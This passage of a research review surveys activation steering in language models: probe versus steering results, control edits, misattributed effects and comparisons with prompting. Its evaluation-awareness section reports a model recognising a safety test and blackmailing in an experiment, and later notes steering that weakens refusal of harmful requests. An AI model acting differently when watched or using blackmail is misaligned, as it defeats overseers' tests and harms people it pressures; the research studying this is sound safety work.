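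If subtracting a vector fails to reverse the effect of adding it, that doesn't always count against the vector, because a behaviour the model almost never shows can't become much rarer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control (2026)* used a direction related to uncertainty to steer models on questions about real and invented entities. Steering was useful when it pushed a Qwen model (from Alibaba) towards refusing and a Llama model towards making things up, in each case away from the model's default. These tests were exploratory, with only 15 invented and 15 real entities per model.

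### Concepts that a probe can read but steering can't use

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the *realization effect*, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the value of shares they still own, than after a loss they have settled. They used 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already settled, and computed a direction from the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 18 of Google's Gemma 3 4B. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91% of 756 new pairs, and in 93% of 28 pairs that a different language model had written.

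They then asked Gemma for a bet of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5 in each of 648 casino and investment scenarios. Adding the direction at strengths from +50 to +150 did not change the median bet or median risk level. The mean bet rose by 7 to 15 francs, but it also rose by 12 francs at a strength of −50, which should have lowered it.

Without any editing, the direction had seemed to predict the bets. A scenario that scored one standard deviation higher along it received a bet 84 francs larger. Once Walsh and Barkett controlled for features such as the subject and the sum of money, the difference fell to 5 francs, indistinguishable from zero.

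They argue that weakness alone can't explain the result, because even a weak edit should have opposite effects when pushed in opposite directions. But a weak enough edit would leave both effects near zero. They also edited only one layer, at only the last token, and could compare only about three-quarters of the scenarios because of problems with the answer format. A rougher check suggests that the direction has some effect. When they prompted Gemma to label each scenario directly, it answered "realized" 14% of the time without steering, 20% at +100 and 12% at −100. But only 52% of its unsteered labels were correct, while the direction separated 81% of the pairs in the same scenarios. Gemma's activations therefore contained a distinction that the model could hardly use, even when prompted to make it.

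In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied when during training a readable concept becomes usable, testing six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight checkpoints on four kinds of task. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model (an AUC of at least 0.99). The models' own answers took much longer to improve. The largest model's answer scores had an AUC of 0.52 early in training and 0.91 at the end.

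To test for control, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations, measured the change e in the answer's score, and compared it with the changes from random directions of the same length:

z = (e − mean of random effects) / (standard deviation of random effects)

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2. In four of the other five, all in the first 2,000 steps, z was below −2, so pushing towards the answer made it less likely. z was above 2 only for the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect had gone by the next checkpoint. About two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so five is not striking, although the early cluster of negative results suggests there may be a real effect early in training.

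The test may also have missed small effects. The largest change anywhere was 0.016 logits, while a typical random edit in the 12-billion-parameter model changed the score by 0.033. Xun replies that stronger edits along the probe's direction had no greater effect. The study also reports that steering achieves at most 0.11% of the available "headroom", but this figure is hard to interpret because it divides a change in logits by a length in activation space. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models supported the same conclusion, but rules set in advance meant it could count only as weak support.

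These results are better evidence about probe directions than about steering in general. Castillo and colleagues changed what Pythia-2.8B wrote by steering with a difference of means, but this ruined its fluency. *How Language Models Choose Sides (2026)* found a similar weakness in a study of conflicts between system and user instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. A single probe for all four kinds of conflict steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less well than the average of four separate probes, even though the two directions were nearly parallel. The single probe had mostly learned the conflicts that produced the largest differences in activations.

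### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such failures by splitting the effect of a small edit into three factors. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to words typical of that concept. Suppose v is the edit, J is the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into changes in the logits, and r marks each of the concept's words with 1 and all other words with 0. Then

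change in probability ≈ σ<sub>p</sub>(Jv) × σ<sub>p</sub>(r) × Corr<sub>p</sub>(r, Jv)

where σ<sub>p</sub> is a standard deviation and Corr<sub>p</sub> a correlation, both of which weight each word by its current probability.

The first factor, *capacity*, is how much the edit moves the logits relative to one another. The second, *responsiveness*, is how much room the concept's words have to gain or lose probability. They have little room if they are already very unlikely or almost certain. The third, *alignment*, is whether the logits that rise belong to the concept's words.

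Suppose "lease" has a probability of 0.2, "garden" has 0.2, and all other words share 0.6. An edit that raises the logit of "lease" by 0.1 has a capacity of 0.04, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 1. The product is 0.016, so the probability of "lease" rises to about 0.216. If the edit raises the logit of "garden" instead, capacity and responsiveness stay the same but alignment is −0.25, so the probability of "lease" falls by about 0.004. If "lease" had started at a probability of 0.0001, its responsiveness would have been only 0.01.

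Shafran and Geva used difference-of-means vectors to steer four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, testing 50 concepts on 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering towards a concept could suppress it. The formula already implies something like this for tiny edits, but the experiment shows that the factors vary enough between ordinary passages for the same vector to work in one and fail in another.

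Most of a model's sensitivity was limited to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. These directions changed with the context, as did the best direction for promoting a given concept. In most of the models, the best directions for two passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. The effect of a push also depended on its position. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", pushing towards green at the word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the last word, although the output was more than three times as sensitive to edits at the last word.

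This complicates anchoring because training can fix the direction a model uses to represent red, but later layers may be sensitive to that direction only in some sentences.

Shafran and Geva used their analysis to build *Causal Probes*, each restricted to the 128 directions with the most capacity in the concept's training texts. Median steering performance, a harmonic mean of concept and fluency scores, improved by 29% overall, with gains from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on information that has little influence on the output. The practical gain is smaller than it sounds, because Causal Probes often did about as well as a simple difference of means.

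### Predicting the effect before the edit

Capacity also predicts how much an edit will change the output. Shafran and Geva measured this change as a *KL divergence*, which is how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The divergence should be roughly ½α²vᵀGv, where α is the strength and G is a matrix calculated from the unedited model. The predictions closely matched the measured changes over a wide range of strengths. For Steerling's score edits, the sum over concepts gives the exact change in every logit rather than an approximation.

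In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of steering without running the model. For each SAE feature related to refusal, they found the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions had many close neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in the same-numbered layer of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared near the end of the smaller model. The method could roughly rank features by the strength they needed, but it could not predict the strength for a particular feature.

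Khan and colleagues' explanation implies that this is a mixed success. Pushing along one feature also pushes along its neighbours, and if these promote refusal too, the model reaches the refusal threshold sooner. The easiest features to steer may therefore be the least selective. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, so their results don't show whether this is true.

### Control edits

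The most common control is a random direction of the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to the concept's direction, so its effect indicates how much disturbance alone changes the model's behaviour. *The Confidence Manifold (2026)* used this control for a direction meant to make Qwen2-7B answer more accurately. On 617 questions, a random direction lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and a direction orthogonal to the learned one lowered it by 0.3. Neither change was statistically significant.

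However, two vectors of equal length may disturb a model by very different amounts. In Shafran and Geva's models, difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, so a concept vector can outperform a random vector just because it points in a direction the model is sensitive to. One remedy is to compare the concept vector with a vector for an unrelated concept, found by the same method. If a vector for baking makes a chatbot as polite as the politeness vector does, the concept of politeness wasn't the cause. Basu and colleagues used this kind of control when they edited random concepts in Steerling.

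Another remedy is to make every vector disturb the model by the same amount. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) scale each vector until it causes a KL divergence of about 0.1 on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. They set the strengths without looking at the behaviour scores, so they can't tune a favoured vector to do well.

Comparing two learned vectors at the same α has a similar problem, because the vectors can differ in length. Pair differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5 but their mean has length 3. Braun found this pattern across datasets, where the individual differences had similar lengths but the averaged vectors did not. Without rescaling, the behaviour with more consistent examples is steered more strongly at the same α.

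Adding a vector to an activation can change its length as well as its direction. For example, adding (3, 0) to (3, 4) gives (6, 4), which is about 7.2 long instead of 5. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition (2026)* separates the two changes by comparing edits that reach the same angle, with and without restoring the original length. In this example, restoring the length would give about (4.2, 2.8). If the model behaves the same way with the length restored, the effect came from the change in direction.

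Finally, whoever scores the outputs shouldn't know which edit produced them. Automatic judges also need to be checked against human ratings. Luo and colleagues had three people rate anonymised responses. Their automatic judge scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement, below the 0.80 they had required, so they treated the results that depended on it as descriptive only.

### Effects credited to the wrong cause

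A steering vector may have a large effect, greater than that of random directions, but act on a different concept from the one intended. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. If a vector controlled the model's judgement, it should have shifted the model's answers towards whichever letter now meant "expected".

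Steering mostly favoured the old letter. With the original letters, it raised the target answer's log-probability relative to the alternative's by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. Under the five other letter assignments, the effect on the old letters was still between 3.0 and 4.1, while the effect on the intended meanings ranged from −1.0 to 2.2. A component with 15% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96% of the effect on the letters.

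The same thing happened on average in a language-inference task, but in a dataset about everyday behaviour the vectors mostly followed the meaning. A test with fixed answer letters can't detect the problem where it does occur. The results for Braun's 36 behaviours and the clearest gains from curved steering both rest on multiple-choice answers, so those tests would be worth repeating with the answers assigned to different letters.

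Luo and colleagues examined a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In Qwen3-14B, the vector moved the score for the intended answer by 4.23. Random directions with the same KL divergence moved it by 1.12 on average, so disturbance alone could account for about a quarter of the effect. Reversing the vector moved the score by −3.90, so the rest of the effect depended on direction. But the vector was far from unique, since directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it had 73% of its effect.

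Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter control, rebuilding the vector after swapping the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs. This is meant to remove the concept and keep everything else, but a quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Suppose, for example, that every pair has the same difference d. Swapping some of the pairs gives a shorter multiple of d or −d, and rescaling restores its full length, so the control vector points in exactly the same direction as the original or exactly the opposite one. The more consistent the examples are, the less informative this control is, so they recommend reporting how similar the control vectors are to the original.

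In their most revealing test, they checked whether the vector made models correct users or merely contradict them. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right. They tested two models, each with two ways of scoring answers. Steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. Testing only mistaken users would have made the vector seem to promote truth.

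The results changed again when people rated freely written answers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering raised the rate of correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right. In Qwen3-14B, the gain when the user was wrong was under 2 points. The audit is possible to pass, since a vector for switching from English to French passed its full set of comparisons with control directions in both models.

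Sometimes the wrongly credited part is a component of the edit. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied an edit meant to suppress a trait such as sycophancy:

F(h) = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

Here m is the average activation for text with the trait, C is a conceptor (the soft filter introduced earlier) and β is a scaling factor. The term I − C is supposed to shrink the directions in which such text varies. But with β = 2, a direction that I − C shrinks to 0.9 of its original size ends up at 1.8 times that size. In all 21 cases examined, the complete edit stretched every direction by a factor of at least 1.66.

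To find out what the filter contributed, they removed C and kept m and β. They compared 480 pairs of responses across three models and four traits. The filter changed the text in 285 pairs, but the average trait scores differed by no more than about 5 points out of 100, and every confidence interval included zero. There is therefore no good evidence that the filter contributed to any effect the edit had on the traits. This applies to one setting. The filter makes up much more of the edit at larger apertures, but Razdan and Balamurugan didn't generate text at those settings.

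The same approach would work for Steerling's method for suppressing concepts, which combines a negative injection with lower logits for related words. Running it with only the lower logits would show how much the injection adds.

### Evaluation awareness

Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but those predictions may be wrong if the model can recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail experiment. If a direction controlled whether a model thinks it is being tested, developers could suppress that direction and see how the model behaves when it believes its actions are real.

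Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched six open models for a direction that distinguishes evaluation from real use. They computed it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in phrases such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". In each model's best layer, the direction separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

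The models rarely mentioned being tested. On a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of it), an automatic judge gave 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's responses. A prompt's position along the direction hardly predicted the score of the response. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

Steering towards "evaluation" nevertheless raised the average score by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Results for the fourth steered model, Qwen3-32B, were irregular, and some edits made it return nothing. Steering the other way didn't reliably lower the scores, but they were almost zero before steering.

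This is evidence that the direction can be used to control what the models say about tests. It is much weaker evidence that the models use the direction to decide how to behave. Heidari and colleagues measured the effect against unsteered text, so it includes the general disturbance from the edit. That disturbance could be considerable, because their strongest edits added a vector about as long as a typical activation, far longer than in the blackmail experiment. Since the direction came partly from the word "evaluator", steering along it may simply make a model more likely to write about evaluation.

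The measured rate of awareness also depends on the judge's instructions. When the researchers rescored the unsteered responses on a scale of 0 to 100 with looser instructions, the judge found signs of awareness in 57–67% of responses from the fully trained Olmo models, compared with 3–6% under the original instructions. They read 80 responses that had scored 0 under the original instructions and at least 75 under the looser ones, and only four mentioned anything like a test. The stricter instructions seem better, but the researchers didn't rescore the steered text.

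A more useful test would leave aside the topic of evaluation and compare how often a model lies or cheats when steered along this direction, an unrelated one and a random one. The KL divergence would be the same for all three.

### Isolating the benefit of structure

All these controls concern edits to a single model. They can show that a concept's direction matters, but not that building in the structure was worthwhile, since ordinary models also have usable directions. Testing whether it was worthwhile requires comparison with a second model, trained on the same data with the same compute but without the added structure.

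Suppose an experimenter measures how many percentage points an edit adds to the share of responses that express a concept. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Concept edit | Random edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Ordinary | 35 | 5 | 30 |

The random edits measure the effect of disturbance alone in each model. Subtracting that effect leaves 45 points for the structured model and 30 for the ordinary one, so structure contributes 15 points, less than a third of the structured model's headline figure of 50.

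In this example, comparing only the two concept edits would also give 15 points. But suppose the structured model were easier to disturb, so that a random edit added 20 points instead of 5. The concept edits would still differ by 15 points, but structure would contribute (50 − 20) − (35 − 5) = 0.

The comparison is only fair if the experimenter works equally hard on both models. The ordinary model's direction should come from the same labelled examples that shaped the structured one, with as much freedom to choose the layer and strength. Both models also need room to improve, because a model that already expresses the concept in 80% of responses can't gain 50 points. The result combines the errors of four measurements. If each has an independent standard error of 3 points, the result has a standard error of √(4 × 3²) = 6 points, so a 15-point benefit would be clear but a 5-point one would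 not. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty, and Fraser and Wielopolski's colour networks varied a great deal from run to run.

A third model, with the same concept module or anchor but trained with shuffled labels, could test whether the *meaning* of the structure matters. If it could be steered just as well after a search for steering directions, the benefit would have come from the extra parameters or losses, not from putting named concepts in known places.

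Several studies fill part of the table. Castillo and colleagues' 400M comparison covers the concept edits in matched models, although MANCELLE's edit goes through a separate input. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models* also matched size and data, but compared two kinds of built-in control in protein models. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling with and without steering phases. Both versions have the structure, so the comparison isolates the benefit of training with edits. Basu and colleagues fill the top row by comparing chosen and random concepts in Steerling, but they used a task that the model could hardly do.

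None of these fills all four cells. Doing so with Fraser's colour transformers would take little extra work, because Fraser has already trained anchored and unanchored versions and plans to remove red from the anchored ones. To fill the other three cells, Fraser would need to remove a random direction from the anchored models, then find the direction for red in an unanchored model and repeat both edits there.

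## Side effects and simpler alternatives

Control edits can show that a concept's direction caused a change in output. Someone deciding whether to use the edit also needs to know what else it changed, and whether a sentence in the prompt would have worked just as well.

### Measuring the whole trade-off

Strong edits often make text repetitive or ungrammatical, so evaluations should measure fluency. They should also rate relevance to the instruction, because a fluent answer can drift towards the steered concept and ignore the question. Ordinary capability tests are needed to check whether the model can still do arithmetic and recall facts. To assess safety, evaluations should measure both the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless ones it refuses, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure alone. The edit may also change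 other traits, such as how thorough the model is. All of these results should be compared with the unedited model's on the same prompts.

Side effects usually grow with strength, so it is hard to judge a method from a result at one strength. In a *strength sweep*, an experimenter repeats the measurements at several strengths, from zero up to the point where the text becomes incoherent. Here is an invented sweep for two vectors meant to make a customer-service chatbot concise. "Concise" is the rise in the share of concise replies and "errors" is the rise in the share of wrong answers, both in percentage points.

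| Strength | Vector A: concise | Vector A: errors | Vector B: concise | Vector B: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 5 |

Vector A has the larger effect in every row, but the same strength can mean different things for different vectors, so it is fairer to compare them at the same effect. For a 30-point gain in concision, A adds 6 points of errors and B adds 2. For a 45-point gain, A adds about 13, estimated by linear interpolation between its first two settings, and B adds 5. B is the better choice for any gain up to 45 points. A is worth considering only if the developer needs a larger gain, and at 60 points it adds 30 points of errors.

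Plotted as effect against damage, each steering vector forms a curve as its strength varies, and the better vector is the one that does less damage at the effect the developer needs. A prompt has no strength setting, so it is usually a single point. If a steering curve includes a point with more effect and less damage than the prompt, steering *dominates* the prompt. If the steering point has more effect but also more damage, the choice depends on how much damage the developer can accept.

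### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning, the methods developers ordinarily use. They tested the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the training data were 72 responses in which another language model had included the concept and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma 2 itself.

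The researchers then used each method to work the concept into answers to ten unrelated instructions. For steering, they tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text.

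| Method | Steering score (maximum 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Probes detected concepts about as well as any other method in the table but steered worst, much as in the studies of readable but unusable concepts. Using labelled data to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157.

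Wu and colleagues conclude that steering performs far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. This holds for directions computed from averages, probes or SAEs, but the boundary between steering and fine-tuning is blurry. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights, while LoReFT, which they count as fine-tuning, trains a small edit to the activations. Their ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detection and steering, and does more than twice as well as a difference of means. Training an edit on the responses it should produce seems to matter more than whether it acts on weights or activations. But such training isn't always enough, since a plain vector trained this way scored only 0.026.

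Prompting also gained the most from the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, while LoReFT's rose from 0.71 to 0.77 and ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. This is presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. Models released since Gemma 2 are better still at following instructions, so the gap between prompting and the other two methods may have widened.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor automatic descriptions of their features. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and chose a strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though usually not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours the features, because it includes only topics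 that some feature already matched well and takes LoRA's score from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the original concepts, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than in products.

### Edits trained to compete with prompting

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later introduced RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the response with the concept more likely, and projecting it out makes the other response more likely. This substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting.

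Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined what a prompt does to the activations. They ran the same response through a model with and without the steering prompt before it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When the prompt asked for sycophancy, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. They replaced it with

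h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

where w and b are learned along with v. At a token where w·h + b = 3, the edit adds 3αv. Where it is −1, the edit adds nothing. They trained these parameters to reproduce the prompt's effect, using only responses in which the prompt had worked. The version that acts at every layer is called A-PSR. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personality traits, but prompting remained stronger on complex instructions.

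### A wider count of the damage

AxBench's score leaves out factual knowledge, mathematics and safety. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, an evaluation suite from October 2026, measures these as well. It covers 23 methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting, on the same two Gemma 2 models as AxBench. Most of the methods were trained on all 500 concepts.

The suite has eleven measures of side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, answering harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. Each loss is a fraction of the measure's full range, and the headline figure is the average of these losses, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

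At the strength with its best combined score, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12. Some steering methods had a larger effect than prompting, but all of these did more damage on both models. No steering method dominated prompting at any strength, even though most were tested at 5 to 14 strengths and prompting at only one setting.

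The table gives more detailed results from a smaller test in the suite, which used 50 concepts. These results are for English instructions on the larger model. All changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
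| Crude prompt | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 | 0.985 |
| LoReFT | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.130 | 0.917 |
| RePS | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.142 | 0.879 |
| LoRA | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 | 0.690 |
| Difference of means | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 | 0.346 |
| SAE feature | 0.199 | 0.303 | 0.232 | 0.079 |

RePS expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt, but it was the worse choice because it lost 17 times as much relevance and had a lower combined score. A-PSR had the best combined score but lost more relevance and fluency than the written prompt, so the choice between A-PSR and the prompt depends on the use.

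Prompting can also have a strong effect. The crude prompt, which tells the model to bring in the concept even if the answer makes no sense, had the largest concept gain of any method in this test. On the smaller model, its gain was only 0.765, lower than that of several trained edits.

The ranking could depend on how the average weights the eleven measures, so the researchers recomputed it with a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained undominated in at least 99.8% of these sets on both models. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

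An average can still hide a serious failure. Suppose an edit left ten measures unchanged but made a model that had refused every harmful request answer all of them. Its average loss would be 1/11, or 0.09, which is lower than A-PSR's 0.12, but few people would deploy the edited model. A developer with a particular use in mind should look at each measure separately and set a limit for it.

Results also depend on the test prompts. The training data was in English, and when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concept effect mostly remained, while relevance and fluency fell more. On the smaller model, difference-of-means steering kept 46% of its combined gain in the other languages, and prompting kept all of it.

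All of this evidence comes from two models without built-in concepts. Steerling's one comparison with prompting didn't show an overall advantage for steering either.

Weak edits sometimes improved abilities they were not meant to affect. On the smaller model, some raised general knowledge scores, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Some side effects must therefore depend on how the steered concept relates to the ability being tested, not just on general disturbance.

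### How steering one behaviour changes others

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They studied 67 behaviours, from empathy to caution about code changes. For each behaviour they computed a difference-of-means vector, and they kept the vectors that reliably changed their behaviour, 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They steered with each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, all low enough that the text did not degenerate. A language model then rated every response for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect of steering one behaviour on another is the slope of the second behaviour's rating against steering strength.

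Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions moved the ratings by about 0.007 points in a small control test. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised the model's rating for taking initiative by 1.09 points.

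Many of the effects follow one pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variation. At one end the model explains more, gives examples and takes initiative, and at the other it is terse. Differences in length alone explain at most 19% of the variation. But other factors contribute more than this pattern to about half of the significant effects.

Side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

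A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the steering directions for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the strength of each behaviour in the output equals the activation's dot product with a *readout* vector, (1, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Adding A's direction raises A by 1 and B by 0.5. Adding B's direction raises B by 1 and lowers A by 0.5. The steering directions are orthogonal, so their cosine similarity is zero even though steering either behaviour also changes the other.

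Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour comes first, so it cannot predict effects that change sign when the order is reversed. In the measured data, it explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A vector with low similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusal.

Ong and colleagues' forecast therefore uses separate directions for steering a behaviour and reading it. They used unsteered text to learn a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one's, and a probe r<sub>j</sub> for each behaviour at the later layer. If v<sub>i</sub> is the steering direction for behaviour i, its forecast effect on behaviour j is the dot product of Wv<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub>. The forecast needed at most about 2,000 responses per model, whereas measuring all the effects took about 128,000.

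For new steering directions, the forecasts had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. For the 10% of effects forecast to be largest, the method predicted the direction of the effect correctly 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its advantage over cosine similarity at predicting the direction of effects was not statistically significant.

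This falls well short as a safety check, because the flagged tenth contained only 18–23% of the effects that really were largest. Flagging the behaviours that steering usually changes most would have caught more of them, but identifying those behaviours requires steering many behaviours first. The measurements also depend on an automatic judge. When one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement met the target the researchers had set for only four behaviours.

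Forecasting might be easier in a model that separates concepts by design. If A's readout in the example were (1, 0) and B's were (0, 1), neither edit would affect the other behaviour, and the forecast would be trivially right. Ong and colleagues tested only ordinary models, so their study can't show whether forecasting is easier in models designed this way.

Their results suggest that separation would solve only part of the problem. Most of the forecasting error came from the probes rather than from W, and fitting new readouts to the measured effects of other vectors raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70. The main difficulty is predicting how a change in activations will change behaviour. Steerling's known sums would help predict the effect on the next token, but its concepts are nearly all topics, and thoroughness is a property of a whole answer. Some side effects also follow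 from what the behaviours mean, since a terse answer has less room for examples however the model arranges its concepts.

### When an internal edit may still be better

The best evidence for internal control comes from tests with hostile prompts. A user can tell a model to ignore an instruction in its prompt, but an edit to the activations contains no instruction to ignore. When Wu and colleagues used RePS to suppress concepts, the suppression withstood jailbreaking prompts that defeated prompt-based suppression. MANCELLE's control input also resisted opposing text better than prompting did.

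Like any run-time edit, this protects a model only if its weights stay private. It may also weaken other defences. Ong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering towards harmless compliance, or towards a style of output, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Reversibility is a weaker argument for steering. Switching off a vector restores the original model exactly, but so does deleting a prompt or unloading a LoRA addition that hasn't been merged into the weights. Steering is easier to reverse than fine-tuning that overwrites the weights. However, switching off a vector in the middle of a conversation doesn't undo its earlier effects. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering a few tokens, sometimes only one, often kept much of the control that comes from steering the whole response. It also did less harm to general capabilities, so brief steering may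 offer a better trade-off than the constant steering used in most comparisons.

A prompt can ask for "slightly more formal" replies, but it has no strength setting to adjust. Ong and colleagues found that ratings rose or fell almost linearly with steering strength over the range they used, which supports the claim that steering offers graded control. However, MANCELLE's uneven response shows that a strength setting doesn't guarantee graded control.

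Adjusting the steering strength during a task can also help. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steered robot-control models to change how high or how fast an arm moved. Strong fixed steering produced the change but made the robot fail more tasks. A learned controller that could weaken the steering at delicate moments, such as when inserting an object, achieved success rates of 74% when steering height and 76% when steering speed, both higher than the unsteered model's.

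The benchmarks hardly test the remaining claim, that steering works where prompting fails. AxBench and the October suite use concepts that a sentence can describe and models trained to follow such instructions, so prompting should do best under these conditions.

A model might have reason to disregard or disbelieve some instructions. Telling it that it isn't being tested, for example, may only make it more suspicious, so editing its activations could work better, although there is limited evidence that such edits change more than what the model writes about tests. The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more encouraging, since adding the "calm" vector stopped the blackmail entirely. To compare steering with instructions directly, researchers could run that scenario with the vector, with a plain instruction not to blackmail anyone, and with neither, and then check how well the model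 handles ordinary email in each condition.
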